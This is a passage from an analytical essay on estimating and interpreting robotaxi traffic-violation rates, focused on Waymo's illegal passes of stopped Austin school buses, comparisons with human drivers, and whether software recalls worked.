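Miles are an imperfect substitute for a count of encounters, which is not available. Austin ISD put the average at 1.5 violations a week, and NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.75 violations per million miles.

This figure is wrong even as a rate per mile, because it divides violations in one Austin school district by miles driven in every city Waymo served. Austin accounts for about 8% of the driverless miles on Waymo's data page. If its share was the same that autumn, the cars drove about 160,000 miles a week there, and the rate would be 9.4 violations per million miles, more than 12 times as high. The corrected figure still doesn't measure violations per encounter.

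### Nineteen violations under three assumptions

Since nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped buses its cars met in Austin, the table tries three totals.

| Assumed encounters | Violation rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.8% | 2.3% to 5.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.95% | 0.57% to 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.11% to 0.30% |

The range accounts for luck, since cars with the same underlying fault could have had 15 violations that term, or 24, depending on which buses they met. For a count of 19, the exact Poisson range is about 11 to 30. If the true average were 11, a count of 19 or more would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30, a count of 19 or fewer would be about as rare. Dividing both ends by the number of encounters gives the range for the rate. For a quick check, an evaluator can add and subtract twice the square root of the count, which here gives 10 to 28.

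The Poisson method assumes that violations happen independently and at a steady rate. The rate in Austin did not look steady, as it rose to nearly four violations a week in early November. The real uncertainty is therefore somewhat wider.

The unknown number of encounters adds far more uncertainty than chance does. Within each row, chance changes the rate by a factor of less than three, but the rate varies by a factor of 20 across the rows. Peña's remark narrows the range a little. If Austin had 8% of the 2,000 to 9,000 weekly encounters, its cars had between 2,000 and 9,000 encounters over the twelve and a half weeks in which the district counted 19 passes. The rate would then be between 0.2% and 1%. This is a guess based on a loose remark, but it suggests that 500 encounters is too low, unless Peña was including buses without their signals on.

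### Adding the violations nobody recorded

If an evaluator can estimate the share of violations that were detected, dividing the count by that share corrects the rate. With 2,000 encounters and 80% detection, 19 recorded passes become about 24, and the rate rises from 0.95% to 1.2%. With 40% detection, they become about 48, and the rate is 2.4%. The ends of the range need the same correction, so at 40% detection the range of 11 to 30 violations becomes 29 to 74. The true range is wider still because the detection share is also an estimate.

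Detection is probably high for the Austin district's own buses, since all of them have cameras. Buses without cameras are easier to leave out of the calculation. If 500 of the 2,000 encounters were with buses from private schools or neighbouring districts, the rate is 19 passes divided by the other 1,500 encounters, or 1.3%. Also raising the 19 to allow for buses without cameras would correct for them twice.

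### How often human drivers pass a stopped bus

The main American figure comes from an annual one-day count organised by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services. In 2026, 101,334 bus drivers in 39 states and the District of Columbia counted 56,024 illegal passes, according to School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026). That is 0.55 per bus, the lowest rate since the survey began in 2011. The highest was 0.88, in 2012.

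Rates vary widely between states. Washington's bus drivers counted 960 passes from 3,419 buses, or 0.28 per bus, according to *School Buses Are Back* (2026), a notice from the state's education office (OSPI). In Texas, 8,007 drivers counted 10,440 passes on one day in April 2023, or 1.3 per driver, and the average was the same a year later (TexEdNews' *Survey*).

*School Bus Illegal Passing*, from MSBO, a Michigan association of school business officials, includes a survey form on which bus drivers record each passing vehicle in its own row. They fill it in as time permits while also driving and watching children, so they probably miss some vehicles. Drivers are also asked to hand in the form when nobody has passed, which helps keep the results from coming only from drivers with something to report.

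The survey gives passes per bus, while an evaluator needs passes per driver who met a bus. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* notes that the survey doesn't account for the number of stops, the volume of traffic or the type of road. It also reports that Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, wants researchers to count the drivers who stop as well as those who don't. Until someone does, the conversion needs two assumptions:

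human rate per encounter = passes per bus per day ÷ (stops per day × drivers per stop who could have passed)

Suppose a bus turns on its signals 40 times a day, and each time one driver arrives with a clear road ahead. That gives 40 chances to pass, so the national rate is 0.55 ÷ 40, or 1.4%. A quiet rural route may have only 20 chances a day, and a busy city road may have 100.

In School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, technology writer Jim Harris reports that Austin's cameras recorded about 8,000 illegal passes between mid-August 2025 and 10 February 2026. Spread over 519 buses and roughly 105 school days, that is 0.15 per bus per day.

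| Source | Passes per bus per day | Rate with 20 chances a day | With 40 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin cameras, 2025–26 | 0.15 | 0.75% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Washington survey, 2026 | 0.28 | 1.4% | 0.70% | 0.28% |
| National survey, 2026 | 0.55 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.55% |
| Texas survey, 2023 | 1.3 | 6.5% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Austin's camera figure is about a ninth of the Texas survey's. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in counting, though Austin may have better drivers than the rest of Texas. A bus driver writes down whatever looks illegal, while in Austin the camera company and then the police discard doubtful cases. Spare buses that stay in the depot also lower the Austin average. Waymo's 19 violations went through Austin's stricter process, so comparing them with the bus drivers' tallies makes Waymo look better than it should.

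The conversion also assumes that robotaxis and human drivers approach buses from each direction in similar proportions. Oncoming drivers made up nearly 64% of the passes in the 2026 survey. If Waymo's cars come up behind buses more often than other drivers do, the human average is the wrong comparison, and an evaluator should compare each direction separately.

### Comparing cars instead of encounters

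Two critics of Waymo calculated violations per vehicle. Harris compared 25 violations among just over 100 Waymo cars with 8,000 among the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin, and concluded that Waymo's rate was 65 times worse. Koopman calculated a rate of 12% for Waymo, from 24 violations among 200 cars, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers in the district's area.

A robotaxi drives far more miles than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and 2,000 vehicles give 1,000 miles a week per robotaxi, compared with perhaps 220 for an ordinary American car. Koopman's 200 robotaxis therefore drive about as far as 900 ordinary cars, which would have received nine violations at his 1% rate. Waymo's 24 violations are still nearly three times as many, but that ratio is much lower than Harris's 65 to one. Harris's ratio is so high partly because many of the 2.1 million vehicles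 rarely go near one of the district's buses.

Both writers also cite the district's figures on repeat offenders. Travis Pickford, the assistant police chief, said that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester didn't get a second. Koopman concludes that people are more trainable than Waymo's cars. But only about 1% of drivers receive a violation in a semester, so if every driver had the same chance of a violation and the fines changed nobody's driving, about 99.5% of those caught would have just one.

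The cameras allow a better comparison, because they record human drivers and robotaxis at the same stops. Waymo's cars committed 25 of about 8,000 passes, or one in 320. If they also made up one in 320 of the vehicles that met a signalling bus with a clear road ahead, they passed buses as often as everyone else. If they made up one in 160, they passed buses half as often. This method needs no assumption about stops per day, and the camera company's filtering affects both groups equally.

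The district could estimate Waymo's share of encounters if it keeps footage of every stop, including those where everyone waited. Staff would watch a random sample and count the Waymos among the vehicles that had a clear road. If one in 320 is a Waymo, they would need to check about 32,000 vehicles to find 100 Waymos. At 40 stops per bus per day, the district's buses would encounter that many in under two days.

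### Waymo's claim to do better

Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its updated cars were better than human drivers around school buses, but Axios reported no figures with the claim. The recall report gives neither the rate for human drivers that Waymo's Safety Board reviewed nor Waymo's own rate.

By January a spokesperson said more firmly, "Our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers." This could refer to collisions, of which Waymo had none at school buses, or it could be a different claim about illegal passes. Koopman noticed a similar ambiguity in another statement, in which Waymo said it was "invested in" performance that exceeds human driving, which a company can say without having achieved it.

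Waymo may have had enough data to support its claim in December, even though the whole fleet had run the new software for only 18 days. At 2,000 encounters a week, the fleet would have had 4,000 in two school weeks. Human drivers at the national rate of 1.4% would pass 56 buses in that many encounters, so a count of 20 for Waymo would have been good evidence for its claim. Waymo has not published its count.

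Outsiders can make a rough comparison using Austin's figures. The district recorded about six more Waymo passes between the update and 10 February, over some nine weeks of school. If the cars met at least 160 buses a week there, as Peña's remark implies, their rate was about 0.4% or less. That is lower than every figure in the table's national row. The middle figure from Austin's own cameras is a fairer comparison, and the Waymo rate is about the same as that. With only six passes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.9% because of chance alone.

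Waymo's share of all the passes doesn't show an improvement either. Its cars accounted for 19 of the first 6,700 or so citations, or one in 350, and for about six of the next 1,300, or one in 220. The difference could easily be due to chance, the totals are rounded, and Waymo's fleet was growing. But the fall in Waymo's violations after November looks less impressive because the district was citing fewer human drivers too.

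Six may also be too low. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update, whereas most of Austin's happened before. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes by January, up from six in mid-November, according to Education Week. If NHTSA's list includes the 25 or so earlier passes from the two cities, it must contain more than 25 later ones, and the two districts' figures account for only about nine of those. The rest may come from Waymo's own records, other cities or the months after February. Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but there could have been passes that weren't cited.

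Waymo's claim is therefore plausible when compared with the national survey, but unproven when compared with Austin's camera data. The company could settle the question by publishing the number of encounters and illegal passes for each software version, along with the rate for human drivers on the same streets.

### Which human driver to compare with

These human rates are averages that include people who break the law on purpose. Harris cites an NHTSA study of why drivers pass school buses, in which over 30% didn't care, 25% were in a hurry, 24% didn't know the law and 12% were distracted.

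The first three reasons can't excuse a robotaxi. If those shares are right, excluding the violations they explain leaves about a fifth of the human total. The national rate falls from 1.4% to about 0.3%, and Austin's from 0.38% to about 0.08%. By this standard, a robotaxi that passes 0.4% of stopped buses does so more often than a driver who knows the law and means to obey it, perhaps five times as often in Austin.

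The average driver is the right comparison for predicting what happens to children at bus stops if robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A robotaxi that illegally passes fewer school buses than the person it replaces makes the street safer, even if it passes some. Koopman argues for a stricter test, that in any specific situation a robotaxi should be at least as safe as "a careful and competent human driver." His standard is better for deciding whether robotaxis are fit to drive near school buses, because stopping takes no unusual skill, the signals are hard to miss, and the law doesn't excuse drivers for being no worse than average. But nobody has measured how often careful drivers fail to stop, so an evaluator has to rely on rough subtractions like the one above.

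### Searching many classes at once

School-bus violations are only one class. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice in November 2026, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand. An evaluator trying to find the next such fault early will probably check dozens of classes at once, and some will show high violation rates by chance.

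Suppose the evaluator tests 40 classes and flags any in which the cars break the rule significantly more often than human drivers, at the usual 5% level. If the cars break the rule exactly as often as human drivers in every class, the evaluator will still flag about two of the 40. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the classes are independent. Splitting each class by city and by month produces many more false alarms because it adds many more tests.

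The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the level becomes 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125, and the chance of any false alarm across all 40 classes drops to 5% or less. If human drivers would have committed ten violations in a class over the same encounters, the correction raises the threshold for flagging that class from 16 violations to 22.

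The correction also makes real faults harder to detect. If the cars commit violations in that class at 1.8 times the human rate, the single test detects the excess about 71% of the time and the corrected one only about 20%. An evaluator who is deciding where to look next does better to keep the looser threshold, accept a couple of false alarms, and test each flagged class on encounters from a later period. The strict threshold makes more sense when the evaluator has no second set of data and is about to accuse a company in public.

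The number of tests has to include the classes that showed nothing notable. The same problem occurs in reverse when a company examines 40 classes and announces only the three in which its cars did best. Readers can't correct for this unless they know about the other 37.

Austin's 19 passes don't need the correction because the district searched only for the class already seen in the Atlanta video, and it used a separate set of records.

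## Telling a systematic fault from scattered errors

Two driving systems that meet the same 1,000 kinds of situation equally often can both fail 1% of the time in different ways. One fails erratically, with a 1% chance of failure in every kind of situation, while the other always fails in ten kinds and never in the other 990. Over 100,000 encounters, each will fail about 1,000 times, and more driving won't separate their average failure rates.

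The difference matters a great deal to people who live near one of those ten situations. Suppose one of them is a school bus on a certain kind of street, and a robotaxi meets the bus there on each of 180 school days. The erratic system would pass the bus about twice a year, and the blind-spot system would pass it every school day.

Repeating a failed case distinguishes the erratic system from the one with a blind spot. The erratic system fails again 1% of the time, while the one with a blind spot fails every time. If an evaluator thought the two equally likely before the repeat, a second failure would make them 99% sure of a blind spot, and a success would rule it out.

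Many real faults fall between systematic and scattered. If 100 kinds of situation make up a tenth of all cases, a system that fails 10% of the time in those and never in the rest also has an overall failure rate of 1%.

| | Erratic | Patchy | Blind-spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Kinds expected to fail twice, if each is tried twice | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Failures expected in 100 repeats of a failed case | 1 | 10 | 100 |

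An evaluator learns little from one repeat, because the patchy system will probably succeed on it. A hundred repeats are usually enough to tell the two systems apart. The patchy system fails at least five of them about 98% of the time, while the erratic system does so in about one of every 300 sets of a hundred.

This count has to exclude the original failure, because the evaluator chose the case because the car failed in it. If the original failure were included, ten repeats without a failure would give a failure rate of 9%, even if the true rate were 1%.

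### Replaying the case

Engineers usually repeat a case in simulation, because they can't recreate the same children boarding the same bus in the same traffic. They load the recorded scene, run the software version that the car was using, and check whether the mistake recurs. The other road users in the simulation have to react to the simulated car. If they only follow their recorded paths, a driver may hit the car from behind when it brakes earlier than the real car did, and that crash would be an artefact of the replay.

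An exact replay can also make a fluke look systematic. A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so the same sensor data will normally lead to the same decision. Suppose a stray reflection hid the stop arm for half a second. The recording contains the reflection, so the car will fail in every replay, even if it would have stopped on any other afternoon. Exact replays are therefore no substitute for the repeats in the table, which are new encounters of the same kind, each slightly different.

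A clean replay isn't conclusive either, because the simulation may leave out whatever caused the failure. In the January 2026 pass in Austin, a remote agent wrongly told the car that it wasn't facing a school bus with active signals. The car might well have waited in a simulation whose remote agents always answered correctly.

### Varying it slightly

An evaluator can avoid the problem of exact replays by changing the scene slightly each time. For a school bus, the evaluator could move the bus five metres, start its signals a second later, dim the daylight or bring the car in from a side street. If the car fails in two of 200 variants, the original failure was probably a fluke or depended on a very specific condition. If it fails in 150, the fault is broad, and the 50 successes help show its limits. If the car fails at every distance but only when it arrives from a side street, the evaluator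 has also found the boundary of the violation class.

Engineers inside the company can vary the software too. Waymo's school bus fault occurred only when a new prediction method and an older feature were both present, so removing either one in simulation should have made the failure disappear.

Outsiders have to vary the conditions on real roads or in a parking lot, as the Austin school district did when it lined up seven makes of bus for Waymo's cars. Getting enough runs is difficult. If a car passes one stopped bus in ten, testers need 29 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

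Some violations are much easier to test for repeatedly. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in those zones, which the agency began reviewing on 9 October 2026. The petitioner sent links to three videos, which can't establish a rate because they were chosen to show speeding. But a school zone has a fixed location and regular hours, so someone could ride through the same one 30 times and record the speed each time.

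### Looking for clusters

An evaluator who can't repeat anything can still check whether the recorded failures cluster in particular places or at particular times. Scattered errors should be spread across places and times roughly in proportion to the number of encounters in each.

People tend to overestimate how strongly two violations at the same junction suggest a systematic fault. Suppose a fleet runs 50 red lights in a region with 10,000 equally busy junctions. If the errors are scattered at random, there is about a 12% chance that at least two happen at the same junction. Real traffic is less even, and if nearly all of the driving goes through 1,000 junctions, that probability rises to 71%. Three violations at one junction would be much stronger evidence, since scattered errors would produce that only about 2% of the time even with the traffic concentrated on 1,000 junctions.

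Uneven reporting can also produce a cluster of reports, as when one commuter files a complaint after every bad morning or police watch a particular corner. Investigators can check for this by dividing the number of reported failures by the number of encounters at that place, then looking for failures at similar places that nobody was watching.

Errors can cluster by driving conditions as well as by location. Many Tesla owners who complained of "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply for no visible reason, reported it on fast, sunny roads with shadows across them. These conditions are more useful to an engineer than a street name because they suggest what to vary in the next simulation.

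### Looking for a jump after a release

If a new software version introduces a fault, violations should rise when the version reaches the cars. But other things change on the same dates.

Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025, the day after Austin's schools opened. If the cars met ten stopped school buses a week in July and 200 a week in September, and passed 5% of them throughout, violations would rise from one every two weeks to ten a week with no change in the driving. A chart of weekly violations with the release date marked would make the new software look responsible.

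Comparing rates per encounter removes most of this problem, and the slow rollout provides a much better baseline than July. Waymo didn't deploy the release broadly until mid-September, so for nearly four weeks most of its cars were still using the older software around school buses during term. Suppose the cars made 4 illegal passes in 2,000 encounters on the old version and 16 in 2,000 on the new one. If the versions were equally good, each of the 20 passes would be equally likely to come from either one, and the new one would account for 16 or more about 0.6% of the time. Comparing the two versions in the same city during the same week would be better still, since it would also remove the effects of darker mornings and a growing fleet.

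Complaints are a worse basis for this test than camera footage because publicity changes how many people complain. NHTSA described this problem in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) when it closed its phantom braking case that June. Some of Tesla's data fitted the company's mid-2021 switch from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. But complaints to the agency began rising only in November, and they also tracked a recall, news stories and the opening of the investigation.

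NHTSA had 314 complaints when it opened the case in February 2022 and eventually had complaints about 1,182 vehicles. Most seem to have arrived after the case opened, although Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem in February and March that year. Someone judging the updates by that spring's complaints could have concluded that they made the problem worse. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have caused the decline, but owners may also have got used to the braking or tired of reporting it. The agency had found no collisions and closed the case because the hazard appeared low, but it stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

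### Tesla at red lights

The cluster test played a part in a larger investigation of Tesla. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, not an ADS, because a human driver supervises while it steers, brakes and accelerates. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. The agency had 58 incidents on file, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

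Most of the reports fell into two groups. In one, cars entered junctions against a red light, and six such cases ended in crashes with other vehicles. In the other, cars moved into opposing lanes, for instance while turning or by crossing a double yellow line. The agency had 18 complaints about each.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's police and transport authority, the investigators wrote that the problem "may be repeatable." Their caution is appropriate, because they didn't publish how many incidents happened there or how many cars on FSD had waited for green. Still, a fault that depends on something at one junction, such as the position of its signals or a map error, would probably recur there.

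The agency understands that Tesla has since taken action to address the issue at the Joppa junction, but it doesn't describe what Tesla did. If Tesla corrected a map, it may have fixed the only place with the problem. If the layout confused the software, the same fault could still occur at any junction built the same way, and the fix at Joppa has mainly removed the best place to reproduce it.

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely first, as it did in many of the school bus passes. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed those crashes too.

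The number of reports can't show how common the fault is. A supervising driver who brakes in time prevents the violation and may never report the fault, so it could recur every day at one junction and produce almost no reports. NHTSA partly addressed this in December by including attempted violations in its questions to Tesla (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then NHTSA had 80 reports. Complaints alone had risen from 44 to 62 in under two months, and news of the investigation probably prompted some of them.

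The answers to these questions would let the agency run most of the tests described above. It asked for the time, coordinates, software version and map version of each incident, and whether the car's perception had conflicted with its map. It also asked for monthly totals of miles driven with FSD engaged, and an account of how consistently the system obeys the law for each type of violation. Mileage is a weak denominator here, as it is for school buses, because the agency didn't ask Tesla how many red lights the cars had met.

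Tesla needed more time to find the incidents. Asianet Newsable reported that Tesla told the agency a keyword search of its records had returned many items unrelated to violations, and that it still had 8,313 to check by hand at about 300 a day. That number reflects how broad the search terms were, so it can't be used as a count of violations.

The last public step appears to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), which gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its account of the crashes. As of early December 2026, the agency doesn't seem to have published a conclusion. In news reports, it is easy to confuse this investigation with a separate one into how FSD performs in poor visibility. According to NHTSA records, that one has moved up to an engineering analysis, the stage after a preliminary evaluation.

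### One flooded road

Sometimes a single failure is enough to reveal a systematic fault. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) describes how floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into Salado Creek during heavy rain in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

One incident was enough to point to a systematic fault because the car detected a flooded stretch that might be impassable, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and slowed down but didn't stop. Waymo defined the defect in the same terms in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026): on higher-speed roads, its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water. If the software treats slowing as an adequate response to a flood, the next car to meet one may well do the same. Knowing what the car detected and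 how it responded is more useful here than a second incident, and waiting for one could have led to a death.

Waymo's report lists 3,791 affected systems and estimates that 100% have the defect, but it doesn't give the probability that a car with the defect would drive into a flood. It also doesn't explain why the defect is confined to faster roads. An evaluator would want to see the scene repeated with other speed limits and water depths before accepting that boundary.

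On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely. These restrictions reduce encounters with floods but don't necessarily change what a car does when it encounters one. A permanent remedy was still in development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

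Traffic Technology Today reported that early that month a Waymo car had stalled because of water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin, while human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty. Stopping for water shallow enough to drive through is the opposite mistake, so this event doesn't count as a repeat. Grouping both events under "flooding" could make a fault look better established than it is.

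### Emergency scenes

Regulators sometimes announce a pattern without giving the counts behind it. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars that it had identified "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented cases of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or not responding to flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

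The agency called this a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, the term means that a system works as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Such a weakness is systematic almost by definition, since it will still be there the next time a car encounters a fire engine. The agency also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases." Fleets that drive in cities all day will keep encountering ambulances, so a company can't reasonably call these failures bad luck, as it could if it lost one car to a freak event.

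The evidence for the pattern is harder to judge. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's review of that summer's policy changes, points out that the letter names no company and sets no performance standard. The letter also doesn't give the number of incidents or encounters, so nobody outside the agency can calculate a rate. Its list mixes several kinds of violation. A car that doesn't recognise a flare and a car that recognises an ambulance but stops in its way probably need different repairs, and different companies' cars run different software.

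Similar failures at several companies could still mean that this kind of scene is hard for current technology in general. NHTSA would have to publish results for each company and each class to show that. The police hand signals behind one of Waymo's November recalls are a narrower class, specific enough to replay and vary.

The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill introduced after the letter, would require NHTSA to set minimum performance standards within two years. It would also let authorities order driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours during an emergency. Such an order protects the firefighters, but it also prevents the encounters needed to judge whether the cars have improved.

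### Finding weak spots nobody has named

Replays, variations and clusters all start with a failure that somebody noticed and a guess about the kind of situation it belongs to. Medical imaging researchers faced the harder problem of weak spots that no label in their data described.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) includes the example of a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its score was the chance that it would rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients whose X-rays showed a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without a visible drain.

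The model had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise the drain. It therefore worked better on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated than on those for whom a missed diagnosis would matter most. The overall score did not show this, and the dataset had no label for drains, so somebody with medical knowledge had to think of checking for them. The school bus equivalent would be a car that stops reliably when other vehicles are already waiting but often fails to stop when it is first in line.

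Later researchers tried to automate the search. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used a network trained on pictures and text together to turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images with similar content. The method then looks for groups of images that have similar lists and on which the model makes similar errors, and proposes a description of each group in words. In 1,235 test cases where the researchers already knew the weak subgroup, it found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed most of them, a clean report from such a tool would have been poor evidence that a model had no weak subgroups.

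Once a method has found a group, a person still has to work out what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people 40 groups found by two such methods and asked them where an object-detection model was weak. The tools helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but people had trouble forming correct hypotheses from the groups.

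*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) has a person direct the search. The user describes a suspected weak spot in words, the tool fetches new images that fit, and a language model suggests what to try next. The groups that users found this way had failure rates two to three times as high as those from automatic clustering, probably because fetching new images tests whether a failure repeats. A cluster built from old errors may consist of chance errors on images that happen to look alike, especially after a search through thousands of possible groups. In that case, the high failure rate won't recur on new images.

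A robotaxi company could follow the same procedure by describing a situation, such as a school bus partly hidden by a delivery van, and pulling every matching scene from its fleet's recordings. Outsiders can propose descriptions, but they need the company to run the search.

### Right once and right every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on customer-service tasks and measured how often a model completed the same task on every one of several attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only roughly a quarter of them on all eight attempts.

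Those two numbers are enough for a rough diagnosis. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, the rate of eight straight successes would have stayed at 61%. The actual result lies between the two, so the model did some tasks reliably and was quite inconsistent on others.

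Models have improved greatly since then, but there is still a gap between single-try and consistent success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people. Models that were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

That fall is evidence of scattered errors. If a question counts as correct only when every attempt is right, a model that always missed the same 3% of questions would score 97% after any number of attempts, while one with an independent 3% chance of error each time would drop to 86% after five. But if the attempts use close variants of a question, a fall can also come from a model that answers one wording correctly every time and another wrongly every time. That model has a small systematic fault that testing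 only the first wording would miss. Repeating each variant several times shows whether the errors are scattered or tied to particular wordings.

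## Checking whether a fix worked

By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated every car with software that should have kept it from pulling away too early while waiting at a stopped school bus. The cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin through the winter, and at least one did so in a way the new software could not have prevented.

### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. The morning was clear and dry, and the bus had its red lights strobing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law requires. The NTSB describes the rest from video:

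1. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed the bus, using the lane next to the Waymo.
4. The agent answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody crashed. The board hasn't said what the agent could see. Four cars had already passed by then, which may have made it look as if the bus's signals were off, but that is a guess.

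The November update only keeps a car stopped for a bus that the system has identified as signalling, so it couldn't help on East Oltorf Street. There, the car sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus's signals were on, and once the agent answered no, the system presumably treated the bus as not signalling. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA doesn't mention remote assistance.

Other changes might have covered this case. The software could ignore one agent's "No" while the car's cameras show a stop arm, or a second agent could check any answer that would send a car past a school bus. The simplest rule would be to wait until the bus moves off, since the delay matters little when the car is empty.

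This matters even if agents are careful. Suppose they get questions about one signalling bus in 20 and wrongly answer "No" to one in 50 of those questions. Even if the software made no mistakes, the cars would pass one signalling bus in 1,000, or two a week if the fleet meets 2,000 a week.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December when remote assistance could let a car proceed past a stopped bus, and the answer was due eight days after the agent's mistake. School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote agents. California now has standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, but they don't apply in Texas.

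The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings. The board is still determining the probable cause, and could still partly blame the design of a system that sends a remote person a yes-or-no question and acts on the reply.

### More passes in Austin

Two days later, on 14 January, a Waymo car passed another of the district's buses, on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB doesn't say whether a remote agent was involved. By then the district had counted about two dozen passes since the start of the school year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The NTSB opened its investigation later that month.

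School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* notes that the passes continued despite several attempts to correct them, including a four-hour session in early December with two Waymo cars and seven school buses in a parking lot.

Such a session is useful for learning what different buses look like to the car's sensors, but it is a poor test of whether a fix worked. If each of the two cars had approached a bus every five minutes, they would have made 96 approaches in four hours. Cars that pass one stopped bus in 100 would have a 38% chance of completing all 96 without a mistake. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that triggered the original fault. And the session could have exposed an error like the one on East Oltorf Street only if the remote agents had taken part.

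On 25 March a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028. He had already concluded that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem.

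### Most incidents came after the fix

NHTSA also came to doubt the remedy. On 6 November 2026 it replaced its original school bus investigation with recall query RQ26006, which it announced three days later. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, which *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts at nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns. A clean result would therefore still leave more than a quarter of the fleet unexamined.

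According to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny, NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", and "a majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it doesn't mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

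Saying that "a majority" of the incidents came after the update doesn't account for how many buses the cars met in each period. Suppose the list has 60 incidents, 25 from before the update and 35 from after it. The faulty software was widely in use for about nine weeks. If the fleet met 2,000 signalling buses a week then, its violation rate was 25 in 18,000, or 0.14%. If the later period covered 24 weeks of school and a larger fleet met 4,000 buses a week, the rate was 35 in 96,000, or 0.04%. The rate would have fallen by about three quarters, even though most of the incidents came after the fix. If the cars had met equal numbers of buses in the two periods, the same counts would suggest that the fix had done nothing.

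The filing shows that violations continued after the update, but we can't tell from it whether the update reduced the violation rate. The continued violations matter for a recall because Waymo had told the regulator that the remedy was complete.

What happens next depends on what caused the later passes. If the original fault survived in some situations, the remedy was inadequate. If the passes came mostly from remote agents' answers, the software may have done what Waymo said it would, and the company would need to fix a part of its operation that the recall didn't cover.

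### No citations since March

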